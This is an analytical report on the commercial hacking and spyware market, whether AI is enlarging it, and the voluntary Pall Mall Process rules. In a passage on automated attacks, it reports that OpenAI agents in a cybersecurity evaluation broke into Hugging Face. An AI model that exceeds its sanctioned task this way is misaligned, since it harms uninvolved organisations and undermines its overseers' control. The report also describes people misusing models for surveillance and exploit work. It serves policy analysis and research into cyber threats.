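# AI, the commercial hacking market and the Pall Mall Process

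## How the commercial hacking market works

Commercial cyber intrusion capabilities (CCICs) are tools and services that private companies sell, mostly to governments, for breaking into phones, computers and networks. They include spyware, the software flaws that spyware depends on, and hacking for hire. The term comes from the Pall Mall Process, a voluntary initiative led by Britain and France. At the end of 2026, it is unclear whether AI is enlarging this market and whether the Pall Mall Process can restrain it.

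The claims that the commercial hacking market is growing, that sellers are using AI, and that AI is causing the growth each need separate evidence. Even if the first two are true, the third may not be, since a spyware company can use AI to write its code while its sales rise because more governments want access to more phones. To judge these claims, readers need a rough idea of who sells what to whom, and of how large the trade was to begin with.

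### From a flaw to a phone

A sale usually starts when a security researcher finds a flaw in software, such as a phone's messaging app, and writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to enter or control the device. If no fix exists yet, the flaw is called a zero-day, and even a fully updated phone is open to attack.

One exploit is rarely enough. Phones wall apps off from each other and from the core of the operating system, so an attacker has to get through several walls in turn, with a different flaw for each. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the previous year's zero-days, describe one such chain. It began in the part of the Chrome browser that draws web pages, went on through a flaw in graphics software, and finished in the kernel, the innermost layer of the system. (There are exceptions. A single flaw in the software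 that reads images on Samsung phones was enough to reach every photo and video on the device.)

A researcher who finds a flaw often has no way of meeting a buyer, so intermediaries connect the two. The best account of them is *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. It relies largely on anonymous interviews and roundtables with people from the trade, including some intermediaries. A broker buys a vulnerability or an exploit from a researcher and sells it on, sometimes to another broker. Interviewees put the markup at 10 to 15 percent for each onward sale. At that rate, an exploit that passes through three brokers costs the final buyer a third to a half more than the researcher was paid. The markup figure is based on industry recollection, and no invoices have been published to confirm it.

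Spyware vendors then turn exploits into a product. A vendor may find some flaws itself and buy others. It adds a program that sits on the phone and copies its contents, the servers that control that program, and training for the people who will use it. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, is the best-known vendor.

Some vendors sell to governments directly, while others go through resellers. Unlike a broker, a reseller handles the finished product, often bundling it with technical support and adapting it to local needs. Resellers are useful to a vendor that can't sell to a country openly or prefers not to. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it bought Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought again from a reseller belonging to Intellexa, the group behind the spyware Predator, through a Swiss-owned or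 Swiss-run broker in the British Virgin Islands. Resellers can add substantially to the price. MATIC added nearly $1.5 million when it supplied Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau.

The customer then picks a target. Some attacks require the target to tap a link, while "zero-click" attacks require no action from the target. Either way, the operator can get access to the phone's messages, photos and files, and can often switch on its microphone.

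Intermediaries spread these tools to new buyers, but Roberts and colleagues found that they also limit the market in some ways. Each markup makes the best tools harder for small states and agencies to afford, so anything that made exploits cheaper, including AI, could bring in new customers. Brokers also compete for the same few kinds of exploits, especially those for iPhones and Android phones, and the interviewees worried that some brokers sell one exploit to several vendors. If a defender catches one of those vendors using it and the flaw is patched, all of them lose it.

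### Hack-for-hire

Spyware customers buy a tool and do the spying themselves, whereas hack-for-hire sellers carry out the intrusion and hand over the results, typically someone's emails. Hack-for-hire methods also tend to be simpler. A seller can get into a mailbox without a zero-day by sending a forged message that leads to a fake login page, or by stealing the password some other way. Deceiving a person costs far less than defeating the security of a new phone, so private clients, such as a company in a dispute or one side in a lawsuit, can afford the service.

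The two trades are hard to separate. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) lists several Indian firms as spyware vendors, though others know them for hack-for-hire. One is Appin Security Group, whose apparent offers of hack-for-hire services are still online. Another is BellTroX, which a former Appin employee registered in 2013 and which Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, later named as a hack-for-hire company. The distinction matters for policy because a rule about exporting spyware, or a count of zero-days, will mostly miss a firm that exports no software and uses no zero-days.

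### Counting the sellers

The Atlantic Council's Mythical Beasts project is the fullest public census of the spyware market. For the first edition, in 2024, the researchers started with vendors that journalists and human rights groups had already exposed, then searched company registries and business databases for everyone connected with them. They included a vendor if it advertised spyware publicly, if the press or civil society researchers described it as a seller, or if court records or leaks showed the product. They required at least two open sources for each entry.

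This produced 435 entities in 42 countries, active at some time between 1992 and 2023. Only 49 were vendors, and 20 were suppliers of components such as exploits. The largest groups were individuals (179) and investors (95), and the rest were holding companies, subsidiaries and partner firms. Israel accounted for about 44 percent of the entries, Italy for 14 percent and India for 8 percent.

*Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extended the data to the end of 2024, covering 561 entities in 46 countries. The number of US-based investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31, making the United States the largest source of investors. One of the new investments, in early 2025, went to Candiru, an Israeli vendor on a US trade blacklist since 2021.

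Most of the increase from 435 entries to 561 comes from entities that already existed but had escaped notice, so it doesn't show that the market grew by more than a quarter in a year. Of the 130 entries added in the second edition, 43 were new in 2024. The older ones include a network of resellers in Mexico that had been selling Pegasus to government buyers and had been in business since at least 2011. Of the 130 additions, 89 were individuals or investors and four were vendors.

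| What the 2025 edition added | Number |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 55 |
| Investors | 34 |
| Partners, including resellers and brokers | 18 |
| Suppliers | 10 |
| Subsidiaries | 7 |
| Vendors | 4 |
| Holding companies | 2 |

The researchers also counted a firm as active if they found neither signs of activity in 2024 nor a record of closure. This is defensible when registries are incomplete, but the list probably still includes some dormant shell companies. Graham and colleagues conclude that the market is growing. The rise in US investors is decent evidence that money is coming in, but I would expect the data on the number of sellers to look much the same if the researchers had simply become better at finding them.

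The data has large gaps, the largest of which is hack-for-hire. The project defines spyware as software that gives unauthorized remote access to a device, which excludes firms that only trick people out of their passwords. The definition also excludes "stalkerware" that jealous partners install by hand, equipment that intercepts phone signals, tools that police plug into seized phones, and governments that write their own spyware. Even within the definition, researchers can only find companies that leave a paper trail, and Graham and colleagues complain that the company registries of Israel and India, two of the market's main hubs, disclose little or nothing.

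Revenue would be a better measure of size, but nobody has a reliable figure. Many articles put the market at $12 billion a year. Roberts and colleagues traced that number to a 2019 *New York Times* article, which gave no source.

### Counting buyers and zero-days

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, counts customers instead. In April 2023 it said more than 80 countries had bought spyware. In April 2026 it put the number at around 100, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026), a news report. This is the clearest sign that demand has spread. But the wording suggests that the count includes every country that has ever bought spyware, so a government that tried one product and gave it up counts as much as one that spies on thousands of phones. Both figures are also round, and better intelligence could account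 for part of the rise.

Google's researchers tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. For the first time, they attributed more of them to spyware vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. News articles report different counts. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) gives 15 for the vendors and their customers and 12 for the state groups, while The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) gives 18 and 15.

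Both pairs of figures are right. SecurityWeek explains that Google confidently attributed 15 zero-days to the vendors and 12 to state groups, and marked three more as likely for each. The higher pair, 18 and 15, also fits Google's own text, which attributes nine zero-days to confirmed or likely criminal groups. Adding those nine gives 42, the number of cases in which Google named a kind of attacker.

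The vendors lead by three either way, which is a small margin. Charrier and colleagues point out that several of the exploit chains found in 2025 used three or more flaws, so one extra chain could account for the whole difference. More than half of the 90 zero-days have no attribution. The yearly total has not been climbing either (it was 100 in 2023 and 78 in 2024), so the vendors have gained a larger share of a fairly steady number. Google regards that shift as slow but real, and has seen it build over several years. That seems fair, but the shift doesn't measure how fast the market is growing.

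### Serbia in 2026

One target of commercial spyware was a member of Serbia's student-led protest movement, which has challenged the government since the canopy of a railway station in Novi Sad collapsed in 2024. Apple warned the student that spyware had targeted their iPhone. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the phone with the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights organization. The Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports traces of Pegasus spyware from December 2025 and January 2026. The attack came through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and did not require the student to click on anything.

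According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*, the Citizen Lab believes that Apple had already fixed the flaw with iOS 18.4.1. Apple released that version in April 2025, so the customer seems to have used an old exploit months after it had stopped working on updated phones. Counting new zero-days is therefore a poor way to measure attacks like this.

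CyberScoop reported that the SHARE Foundation found 14 targets in all, including a member of parliament and a local official. The attacks coincided with the run-up to local elections in March 2026. Some used Pegasus, but two phones carried a new version of NoviSpy, a spyware program first exposed in Serbia in 2024. In October, The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) identified a more prominent victim, Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of the students, whose device had been hacked with Pegasus that year. The Citizen Lab describes the attacks as part of a broader campaign of state repression. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, says in *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* that this kind of spyware is illegal in the country.

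Governments that defend spyware say that police and intelligence agencies need it for legitimate investigations. Roberts and colleagues take this claim seriously and oppose a complete ban, partly because they expect that governments without spyware would push harder for built-in access to everyone's encrypted messages. They also admit that the public evidence shows more of the harm than the benefit, because victims can have their phones examined in a laboratory, while successful investigations usually stay secret and few governments have tried to show what spyware has achieved for them. The customers include democracies. Fourteen of the European Union's 27 member states have bought from NSO Group alone, which means that many of the governments now discussing limits on this market are also its clients.

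## Whether AI is enlarging the market

The NCSC predicted growth in the commercial hacking market before AI was part of its argument. In its first assessment of the trade, in April 2023, it judged that rising demand and a "permissive operating environment", meaning roughly that little stood in the sellers' way, would "almost certainly" expand the sector over the next five years. Annabel W, an NCSC team leader, repeated the forecast in February 2024 in *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall*, adding that it assumed no change.

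That forecast makes an AI effect hard to detect. If the market was going to grow anyway, the growth since 2023, such as the rise in the NCSC's count of buyer countries, could have happened without AI. Evidence of an AI effect has to be something that demand and weak rules wouldn't have produced by themselves, such as a fall in exploit prices or new vendors that succeed without experienced exploit writers.

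### What the NCSC expected from AI

The forecasts began to include AI in January 2024, when the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an assessment of the next two years. The agency thought it almost certain that AI-enabled capability would become a commodity in "criminal and commercial markets", giving both states and criminals better tools.

The assessment also has a table of how much uplift AI would give different attackers. The table groups companies that sell to states in one column with organized crime and states that are capable but not among the very best. Less-skilled hackers-for-hire are in another column with petty cybercriminals and activists. The scale is slightly confusing because "moderate uplift" ranks below plain "uplift".

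| Kind of work | Companies selling to states | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire |
|---|---|---|
| Researching a target | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malware and exploits | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network after a break-in | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift |

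In early 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give spyware vendors very little help with exploits, the hardest part of their product to make. The biggest gain in the table went to low-skilled hackers-for-hire, who rely mostly on deception. This was reasonable at the time, because language models could already write convincing emails without spelling mistakes, but exploits still needed experts.

AI's effect on the size of the market is hard to measure because public data is scarcest on hack-for-hire, where AI should have helped most.

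The 2024 ratings were based on the assumption that there would be no breakthrough in "transformative" AI within the two years, and the NCSC warned that one could change the outlook for zero-day exploits. Models have improved so much since then that the "minimal" rating for exploits cannot be used to judge the market of late 2026.

The agency soon changed its emphasis. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, identified AI-assisted work on flaws and exploits as the most significant development the agency expected. The NCSC thought AI would help skilled groups find zero-days if they could adapt models or build their own. It also judged that commercial intrusion companies would "almost certainly" build AI into their products, which could happen without enlarging the market.

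British intelligence analysts give words like "almost certainly" fixed meanings on a shared scale called the probability yardstick. "Almost certain" means a probability of 95 percent or more, "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent and "likely" 55 to 75 percent. A "realistic possibility" is 40 to 50 percent, which is more likely than it sounds. "Unlikely" is 25 to 35 percent, so events with that label should still happen about three times in ten.

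### Automated attacks in 2026

In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that advanced attacks were unlikely to be fully automated from end to end by 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved.

According to CyberInsider, Google's threat report for the third quarter of 2026 described a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. The agents fixed their own errors, and the operation collected thousands of credentials. But Google had not yet seen anyone run an automated system that both discovered zero-days and used them against real targets. A China-linked espionage group had tried to build an agent for scouting targets but had not succeeded.

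In November Google went further in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one AI framework exploited flaws without any human input. The flaws already had fixes, and the framework worked from the patches themselves, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). A patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, and anyone who hasn't installed it is still exposed. The NCSC was right about this part when it said in 2025 that AI would almost certainly make known flaws easier to exploit.

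In the most striking case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and no criminal was behind the break-in. OpenAI lists its account of the incident on its news page, *Security*.

The NCSC's assessment doesn't define "advanced", so whether its forecast has failed depends on how the word is read. If an advanced attack has to include a new zero-day, the forecast may still have held in the third quarter, because Google had seen no attacker automate such an attack from start to finish by then. If it means a break-in with many steps at a serious technology company, the Hugging Face attack qualifies and the forecast was wrong. The second reading seems more natural. Under either reading, it would be risky to plan on skilled humans remaining a bottleneck for long.

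Automation matters less to a spyware customer than to a criminal, because the customer usually wants to hack one particular person's phone, while the criminal will accept any victim. Even in the most automated operations of 2026, in which agents worked for hours or days with little supervision, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes these operations.

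AI may still give vendors a product to sell. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous attackers now stand out by the software they build around a model, which lets the model chain the stages of an attack together. An espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in November 2025 scored 100, the maximum, on the company's risk scale, though it used about as many techniques as attackers who scored in the medium range. Vendors could sell such software to customers who can't write it, but free versions exist, and some of the criminals and activists Anthropic caught were using them.

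### Cheaper exploits with shorter lives

The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*, an article from May 2026, makes the economic case that AI will enlarge the market. The difficulty of finding flaws has held the industry back. For example, only a handful of vendors can keep up a supply of zero-days for iPhones. If AI makes that work faster and cheaper, moderately skilled vendors can expand, and their lower costs make it harder to drive them out of business with sanctions. New companies also need less money to start. If AI also reduces the expertise needed to operate the tools, more people can use them.

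The argument is strongest for companies that already have customers and lack only good exploits. It is weaker for buyers, because exploits are only part of what they pay for. For example, MATIC's markup on Poland's purchase of Pegasus would not have shrunk if the spyware's exploits had cost less.

AI might even reduce demand, as the Atlantic Council article concedes, because a government that can make its own tools with AI has less reason to buy them. Anthropic's September report describes a case in Mali, where one person, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It intercepts traffic on the phone networks and doesn't break into individual phones, so it isn't a direct substitute for Pegasus. But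 a government would once have needed a large contractor to build something like it.

Two Iranian units in the same report also built their own tools, including a browser extension that secretly collected people's social media identities. CyberScoop's headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, gives the company's main conclusion. If that conclusion is right, it is mixed news for vendors, since much of what they sell is scarce skill.

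Defenders have the same technology. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave software companies and other defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that it had held back from general release, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its program for defenders, in August 2026. When defenders find flaws faster, vendors have less time to use the exploits they have bought.

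These two effects can push a vendor's costs in opposite directions. Suppose a vendor pays $2 million for an exploit that works for 12 months, so keeping one working exploit costs it $2 million a year. Now suppose AI halves the price to $1 million, but defenders also use AI, and each exploit lasts only four months. The vendor now needs three exploits a year and pays $3 million, 50% more than before.

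The yearly cost is the price multiplied by 12 and divided by the number of months the exploit lasts. At half the price, the vendor breaks even if exploits last six months. If the price fell to $500,000 and the life to four months, the vendor would pay $1.5 million a year, which is less than before. Its yearly cost falls only if prices fall faster than lifetimes, and there is no good public data series for either.

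The example also shows that "enlarging the market" can mean several things. In the $3 million case, exploit sellers earn 50 percent more, so the market grows when measured by spending. A large vendor can spread the extra cost over dozens of customers, but a small one may have to close, so the number of vendors could fall while spending rises.

Real exploits also keep working after a patch is released, on every phone whose owner hasn't installed it, as the Serbian case suggests. If AI can cheaply turn patches into exploits, vendors could sell a budget product built on old flaws to agencies that can't afford zero-days. Releasing patches faster wouldn't prevent this unless people also installed them faster.

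### Who has been caught using AI

The first known case of attackers developing a zero-day exploit with AI involved criminals, and accounts differ on where the flaw was. The Atlantic Council article places it in Google's own products, while the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) places it in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web browser. The exploit got past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, but only for someone who already had a valid login. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it first and worked with the tool's maker. This may have prevented the attack.

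Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had a tidy, textbook-like layout, long explanatory notes and a made-up severity score. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, but doesn't think the model was its own, Gemini.

That is good evidence that AI can help attackers find new flaws, but weaker evidence about spyware. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted their purpose, and Google says that language models are especially good at spotting this kind of error. One such error is rarely enough to break into a phone.

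Anthropic describes a more productive group, Chinese-speaking operators who used AI to search for flaws around the clock. One project, on network equipment, yielded more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. At least two members were undergraduates, and one was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. If students can do this, the supply of exploits is likely to grow. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) similarly finds that AI is "measurably changing" the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. Neither source connects the extra flaws to sales by commercial vendors.

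The surveillance section of Anthropic's report is the best source on the vendors themselves. Its introduction refers to "commercial spyware vendors", but the section names only one company, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean seller of intelligence products. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it believes S2T, or someone acting for it, was using to build a surveillance platform, probably for Arabic-speaking customers in the Gulf.

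The user gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and had it estimate each author's location, political leanings and demographic group. The system sorted people in Iran and the Gulf into six groups, including clerics, soldiers, young people and the diaspora, and produced briefings in formal Arabic. The user was also preparing more than 255 fake social media accounts.

None of this is hacking in the narrow sense. In 2023, Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, reported on a company brochure that described later steps, in which fake accounts would win a target's trust and lead to phishing and a compromised device. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no sign that anyone had used those later steps on real people. The case supports the claim that sellers use AI, at least to choose targets and prepare to deceive them, which is where the NCSC had predicted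 in 2024 that the gains would be. It doesn't show AI writing exploits for a spyware vendor, or whether S2T gained any business.

OpenAI's reports add little on this point. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, but no hacking company. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) drew on more than 40 networks that OpenAI had reported since February 2024, and found that the people behind them were mostly fitting AI into the way they already worked. An established hacking vendor would probably do the same, which might make its product cheaper without visibly changing the market.

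All these reports come from companies looking at their own customers. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so nobody can use them to estimate how many vendors rely on AI. The reports could also miss the most capable users. A vendor with money and good engineers can run an open model on its own machines, where no AI company will see it. The Malian platform already runs on local models, and banning the consultant's account didn't switch it off. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so its cases involve weaker ones and may understate what the best AI could do for an attacker.

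Ready-made exploit kits can spread to less skilled attackers without AI, because the kits' makers have already done the hard work. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread worldwide using an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, years before language models could have helped. The Atlantic Council article cites two iPhone exploit kits, DarkSword and Coruna, as evidence that AI is already widening the range of attackers, because the kits have reached criminal groups that once lacked the money or skill for such exploits. DarkSword also appears in Anthropic's report, in the toolkit of a Russian espionage group that used AI to manage and rebuild its tools. But neither source shows that AI created DarkSword or helped it spread.

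## What the Pall Mall Process asks and what its critics say

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London on February 6, 2024, without seeking to ban the trade in hacking tools. In the founding declaration, which the UK government posted as *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), the participants accepted that such tools are needed and that many of those on the market have legitimate uses. They objected to "proliferation and irresponsible use", and later defined proliferation as the uncontrolled spread of the tools to governments and private groups. Irresponsible use is hacking that threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace and is done without proper safeguards or in breach of international law.

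A foreign government's representative was blunter at a discussion in Washington in January 2026, saying, "We do want that marketplace." CyberScoop's *Industry, government, nonprofits weigh voluntary rules for commercial hacking tools* describes the discussion without naming the speakers.

The United States had used sanctions, export controls and visa restrictions against spyware. Britain and France chose to cover all commercial hacking tools and look for shared principles (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The declaration lists 26 states, two regional organizations and 14 industry participants, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) points out that the vendors whose products had been linked to abuses did not take part. Katharina Sommer of NCC Group, a British security-testing firm that did take part, asked how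 the Process would "actually reach those whose behaviours and conduct needs to change", The Record reported.

### The Code of Practice for States

The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) contains 47 recommended practices under four pillars: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Governments agreed the Code in Paris in April 2025.

Most of the practices that could affect a vendor's income come under accountability. Governments commit to assessing their vendors' cybersecurity and respect for human rights, and to looking for ways to deny government contracts to those that fall short. Export licensing officials should consider whether the buyer might use the tool for internal repression or serious human rights abuses. A license should also name a specific end user and a lawful purpose, which would make it harder to sell through a reseller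 to an undisclosed customer. Governments also plan to identify penalties, such as prosecution and travel restrictions, for people who carry out or profit from abuses.

Precision is mainly about how governments use the tools. They should limit hacking to lawful purposes, such as national security or the investigation of serious crime, and check that each decision meets principles such as necessity and proportionality. For oversight, they should record how they authorize each use and allow a court, legislature or other independent body to review it. For transparency, the practices include learning more about vendors and their customers, and setting up a process for deciding what to do with software flaws that governments discover.

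The wording is often weak. Seventeen of the 47 practices begin with "exploring", including the one on excluding bad vendors, so a government could follow that practice by discussing the idea, without excluding any vendor. The practices on export licenses and independent review are firmer, but the export section applies only "where applicable and as appropriate", and the whole Code is subject to national law.

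### The Industry Guidelines

The Code left companies' own conduct to be addressed later. Britain and France opened a consultation on it in November 2025 (*UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices*, UK government, 2025). They received 68 responses, 27 of them from private industry, according to *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). Respondents emphasized vetting customers and checking suppliers, but their answers showed that companies did both unevenly.

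Governments endorsed the finished Guidelines on November 11, 2026. Their four pillars are compliance with laws and norms, due diligence, risk management and monitoring, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). Before a sale, a company should vet the customer and assess the risk of misuse. It should build in technical safeguards, such as encryption and limits on access, and after delivery it should keep monitoring who can use the tool.

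Under the Guidelines, a company should halt both sales and support if there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Halting support may matter more, because a customer without new exploits would gradually lose access to up-to-date phones. A credible risk is also a lower standard than proof. But the vendor judges the risk itself, and it loses money if it decides that the risk is real. The Guidelines are even weaker on victims, for whom companies need only "consider" remedies, according to Martin.

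### Hack-for-hire and AI

The 2024 declaration explicitly covers hack-for-hire. Its annex separates companies that sell hacking as a service from "hackers-for-hire", meaning unaffiliated individuals or groups who use their own tools to break into systems for a client. A registered company like BellTroX seems to fit the first description better. The Code uses neither term, but its description of the market includes "services" as well as products. The NCSC also included hacking-as-a-service in the scope of the industry phase, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*.

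The Process may change little for these sellers even though it covers them, because those with private clients need neither government contracts nor export licenses. The Code's most relevant practice is a promise to work together against criminals and other illegitimate private users of hacking tools. Critics quoted by Panagiotopoulos want "hard" regulation to keep the tools away from such groups, but the Process doesn't provide it.

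The declaration does not mention AI. The Code mentions it once, in a passage where governments predict that AI will help defenders but also make intrusion tools more available and harder to regulate. None of the 47 practices deals with that prediction. Starks reports that AI was a key topic when governments met to finalize the Guidelines. The French foreign ministry lists it among the questions for future work.

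The Pall Mall Process doesn't make clear whether it covers AI developers. The Code's list of market participants includes researchers, brokers, investors and operators, but not AI developers. The declaration defines cyber intrusion companies as businesses that offer products or services for penetrating or interfering with computer systems, which doesn't describe the maker of a general-purpose model. However, it also counts "similar high-end capabilities developed by other companies", and a model that can find zero-days might qualify. These definitions are only illustrative. The Guidelines address businesses that develop, sell or finance intrusion tools. The most natural reading is that they cover a company selling an AI agent built to hack phones, but not the company that made the underlying model.

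The Process also doesn't cover tools that governments develop themselves, as Panagiotopoulos notes. If AI lets more intelligence services build their own spyware, the Process will cover a smaller share of government hacking, even if every vendor follows the Guidelines.

### Who has signed

Twenty-seven states support the Code. It had 21 signatories in its first days, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber experts offer lukewarm praise for voluntary code*. The UK government's update log records that Romania, the United States, Finland and South Korea joined next, followed by Latvia and Belgium by October 2025. Martin counted 27 supporters in November 2026, so the total had not grown in a year.

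Eight of the 26 states listed on the 2024 declaration are not listed on the Code: Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Czechia, Malaysia, New Zealand, Norway and Singapore. In April 2025 The Record suggested that Canada and Australia were absent because they were holding elections. Both elections were over by early May, so they can't explain why the two countries have been absent for more than a year. The nine newcomers include Austria and Hungary, which have both had spyware scandals.

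The Guidelines, the Code's companion for industry, have less support. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the text, among them Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. Martin writes that 15 supporters of the Code did not endorse the Guidelines. Subtracting 14 from the Code's 27 supporters gives 13, so his figure is right only if two of the 14 had not backed the Code. Either way, about half of the Code's supporters did not endorse the Guidelines, and the reason isn't clear.

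American support is especially useful because the Guidelines also apply to those who finance hacking companies, and many of those investors are American.

### From a signature to a lost sale

Neither document binds vendors, so any pressure on them has to come from governments. According to Lawfare, the organizers hope to influence vendors' behavior partly through governments' role as buyers.

A government that supports the Code could decide to buy only from vendors that vet their customers and cut off abusive ones. A vendor would then have to decide whether the contract is worth more than the customers it would lose. Export licensing is more direct, because officials in the vendor's home country can refuse a sale. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, aims to help the Code's supporters apply existing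 controls to commercial hacking tools.

Government purchasing rules give a vendor a financial reason to follow the Guidelines only if refusing would cost it more than complying. For example, a vendor might have $50 million in yearly sales, including $20 million from governments that insist on the Guidelines. If complying meant dropping customers worth $10 million and spending $2 million on vetting, it would cost the vendor $12 million, less than the $20 million it would lose by refusing. But if those governments bought only $8 million worth, the vendor would do better to refuse. The number of signatories therefore matters much less than how many of them change their purchasing rules and how much they spend.

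At the Washington discussion, one participant said they had heard nothing that made them want to adopt the rules. Another suggested that governments streamline their purchasing so that a vendor could do business with several at once, which would make compliance more valuable. *From Pegasus to Pall Mall*, by the security company Recorded Future, suggests that the Code is most likely to restrain vendors that sell to signatories, and that the market may split in two, with vendors that have other customers carrying on as before.

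The hacking of the Serbian student shows a limit of the Process. NSO Group is Israeli, and neither Israel, which would license such a sale, nor Serbia, whose agencies the evidence points to, supports the Code. The Process could still work indirectly. Many EU states have bought from NSO Group, and those that support the Code could refuse to buy again unless the company cut off abusive customers. They would have to put protecting people like the student ahead of their own access to Pegasus.

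Two of the market's main hubs, Israel and India, do not participate. Italy, another hub, supports both texts. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, calls Spain's absence "striking." The 27 supporters make up at most about a quarter of the roughly 100 countries that the NCSC counts as customers. Some of the others are very unlikely to join. Freedom House, a US democracy organization, has identified 48 governments that pursue dissidents and refugees abroad, and at least 19 of them use commercial spyware.

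Even governments that support the Pall Mall Process face no penalty for doing nothing, and there is no clear way to find out which ones those are. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, told Starks that countries are acting at the national level but have no proper mechanism for reporting it.

### Whether the Process legitimizes spyware

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, thinks the Process is taking governments in the wrong direction. She told Panagiotopoulos that it moves them from denying they use spyware to embracing it, and that it anticipates further use. She also criticizes the Code for being vague about what human rights law requires and for not settling what happens when domestic and international law conflict.

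The second criticism is hard to dispute. Paulus, who is more favorable to the Process, agrees that there is much debate about what the tests for responsible use mean in practice. A government could call its hacking responsible because a domestic court approved it, even if that court approves every request.

The charge of normalization is harder to judge. Demand for spyware was already widespread before the Process began. Acknowledging that governments use these tools may also be necessary before a parliament or court can supervise their use. Paulus says drafting the Code started new debates inside governments. But an international standard could also reassure a government hesitating to buy spyware. Ní Aoláin would be right if that happened more often than the debates led governments to restrain themselves.

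A related worry is that vendors could use the Process to repair their reputations. NSO Group, which is under US restrictions, could point to its participation as evidence that it had changed. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the Process will not consult companies that are under sanctions, restricted for irresponsible conduct or facing legal proceedings in participating states. An excluded company could still announce that it follows a public set of guidelines. Participants in Washington also disagreed about former offenders. One wanted clear punishment for companies that signed up and then ignored the rules, while another feared that punitive rules would drive away the firms most in need of reform.

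Ní Aoláin also complained that the organizers bring in civil society at the last minute and that work on the Guidelines was moving too fast. The diplomats replied that international demand for quick action was high. The industry consultation lasted about a month, but the final text came almost a year later, so outside groups had some time to influence it. Pytlak says the negotiations shifted the Guidelines from a heavier focus on national security toward a better balance with human rights. That suggests critics had some effect, though they did not get their main demands.

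### Voluntary rules or law

Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted mandatory kill switches, which would let a vendor disable its product after a sale. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer there, told Starks that civil society had also pushed for more transparency and stronger due diligence. She attributed the result to compromise among groups with conflicting views, and said Access Now would keep working with the Process.

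A kill switch would address a weakness of vetting, which cannot show what a customer will do two years later. But it would also give a private company, often a foreign one, the power to stop a police or intelligence operation, which many governments would find hard to accept. It also works only if the vendor learns about the abuse, and for secret operations that would require customers to reveal a good deal about whom they are targeting.

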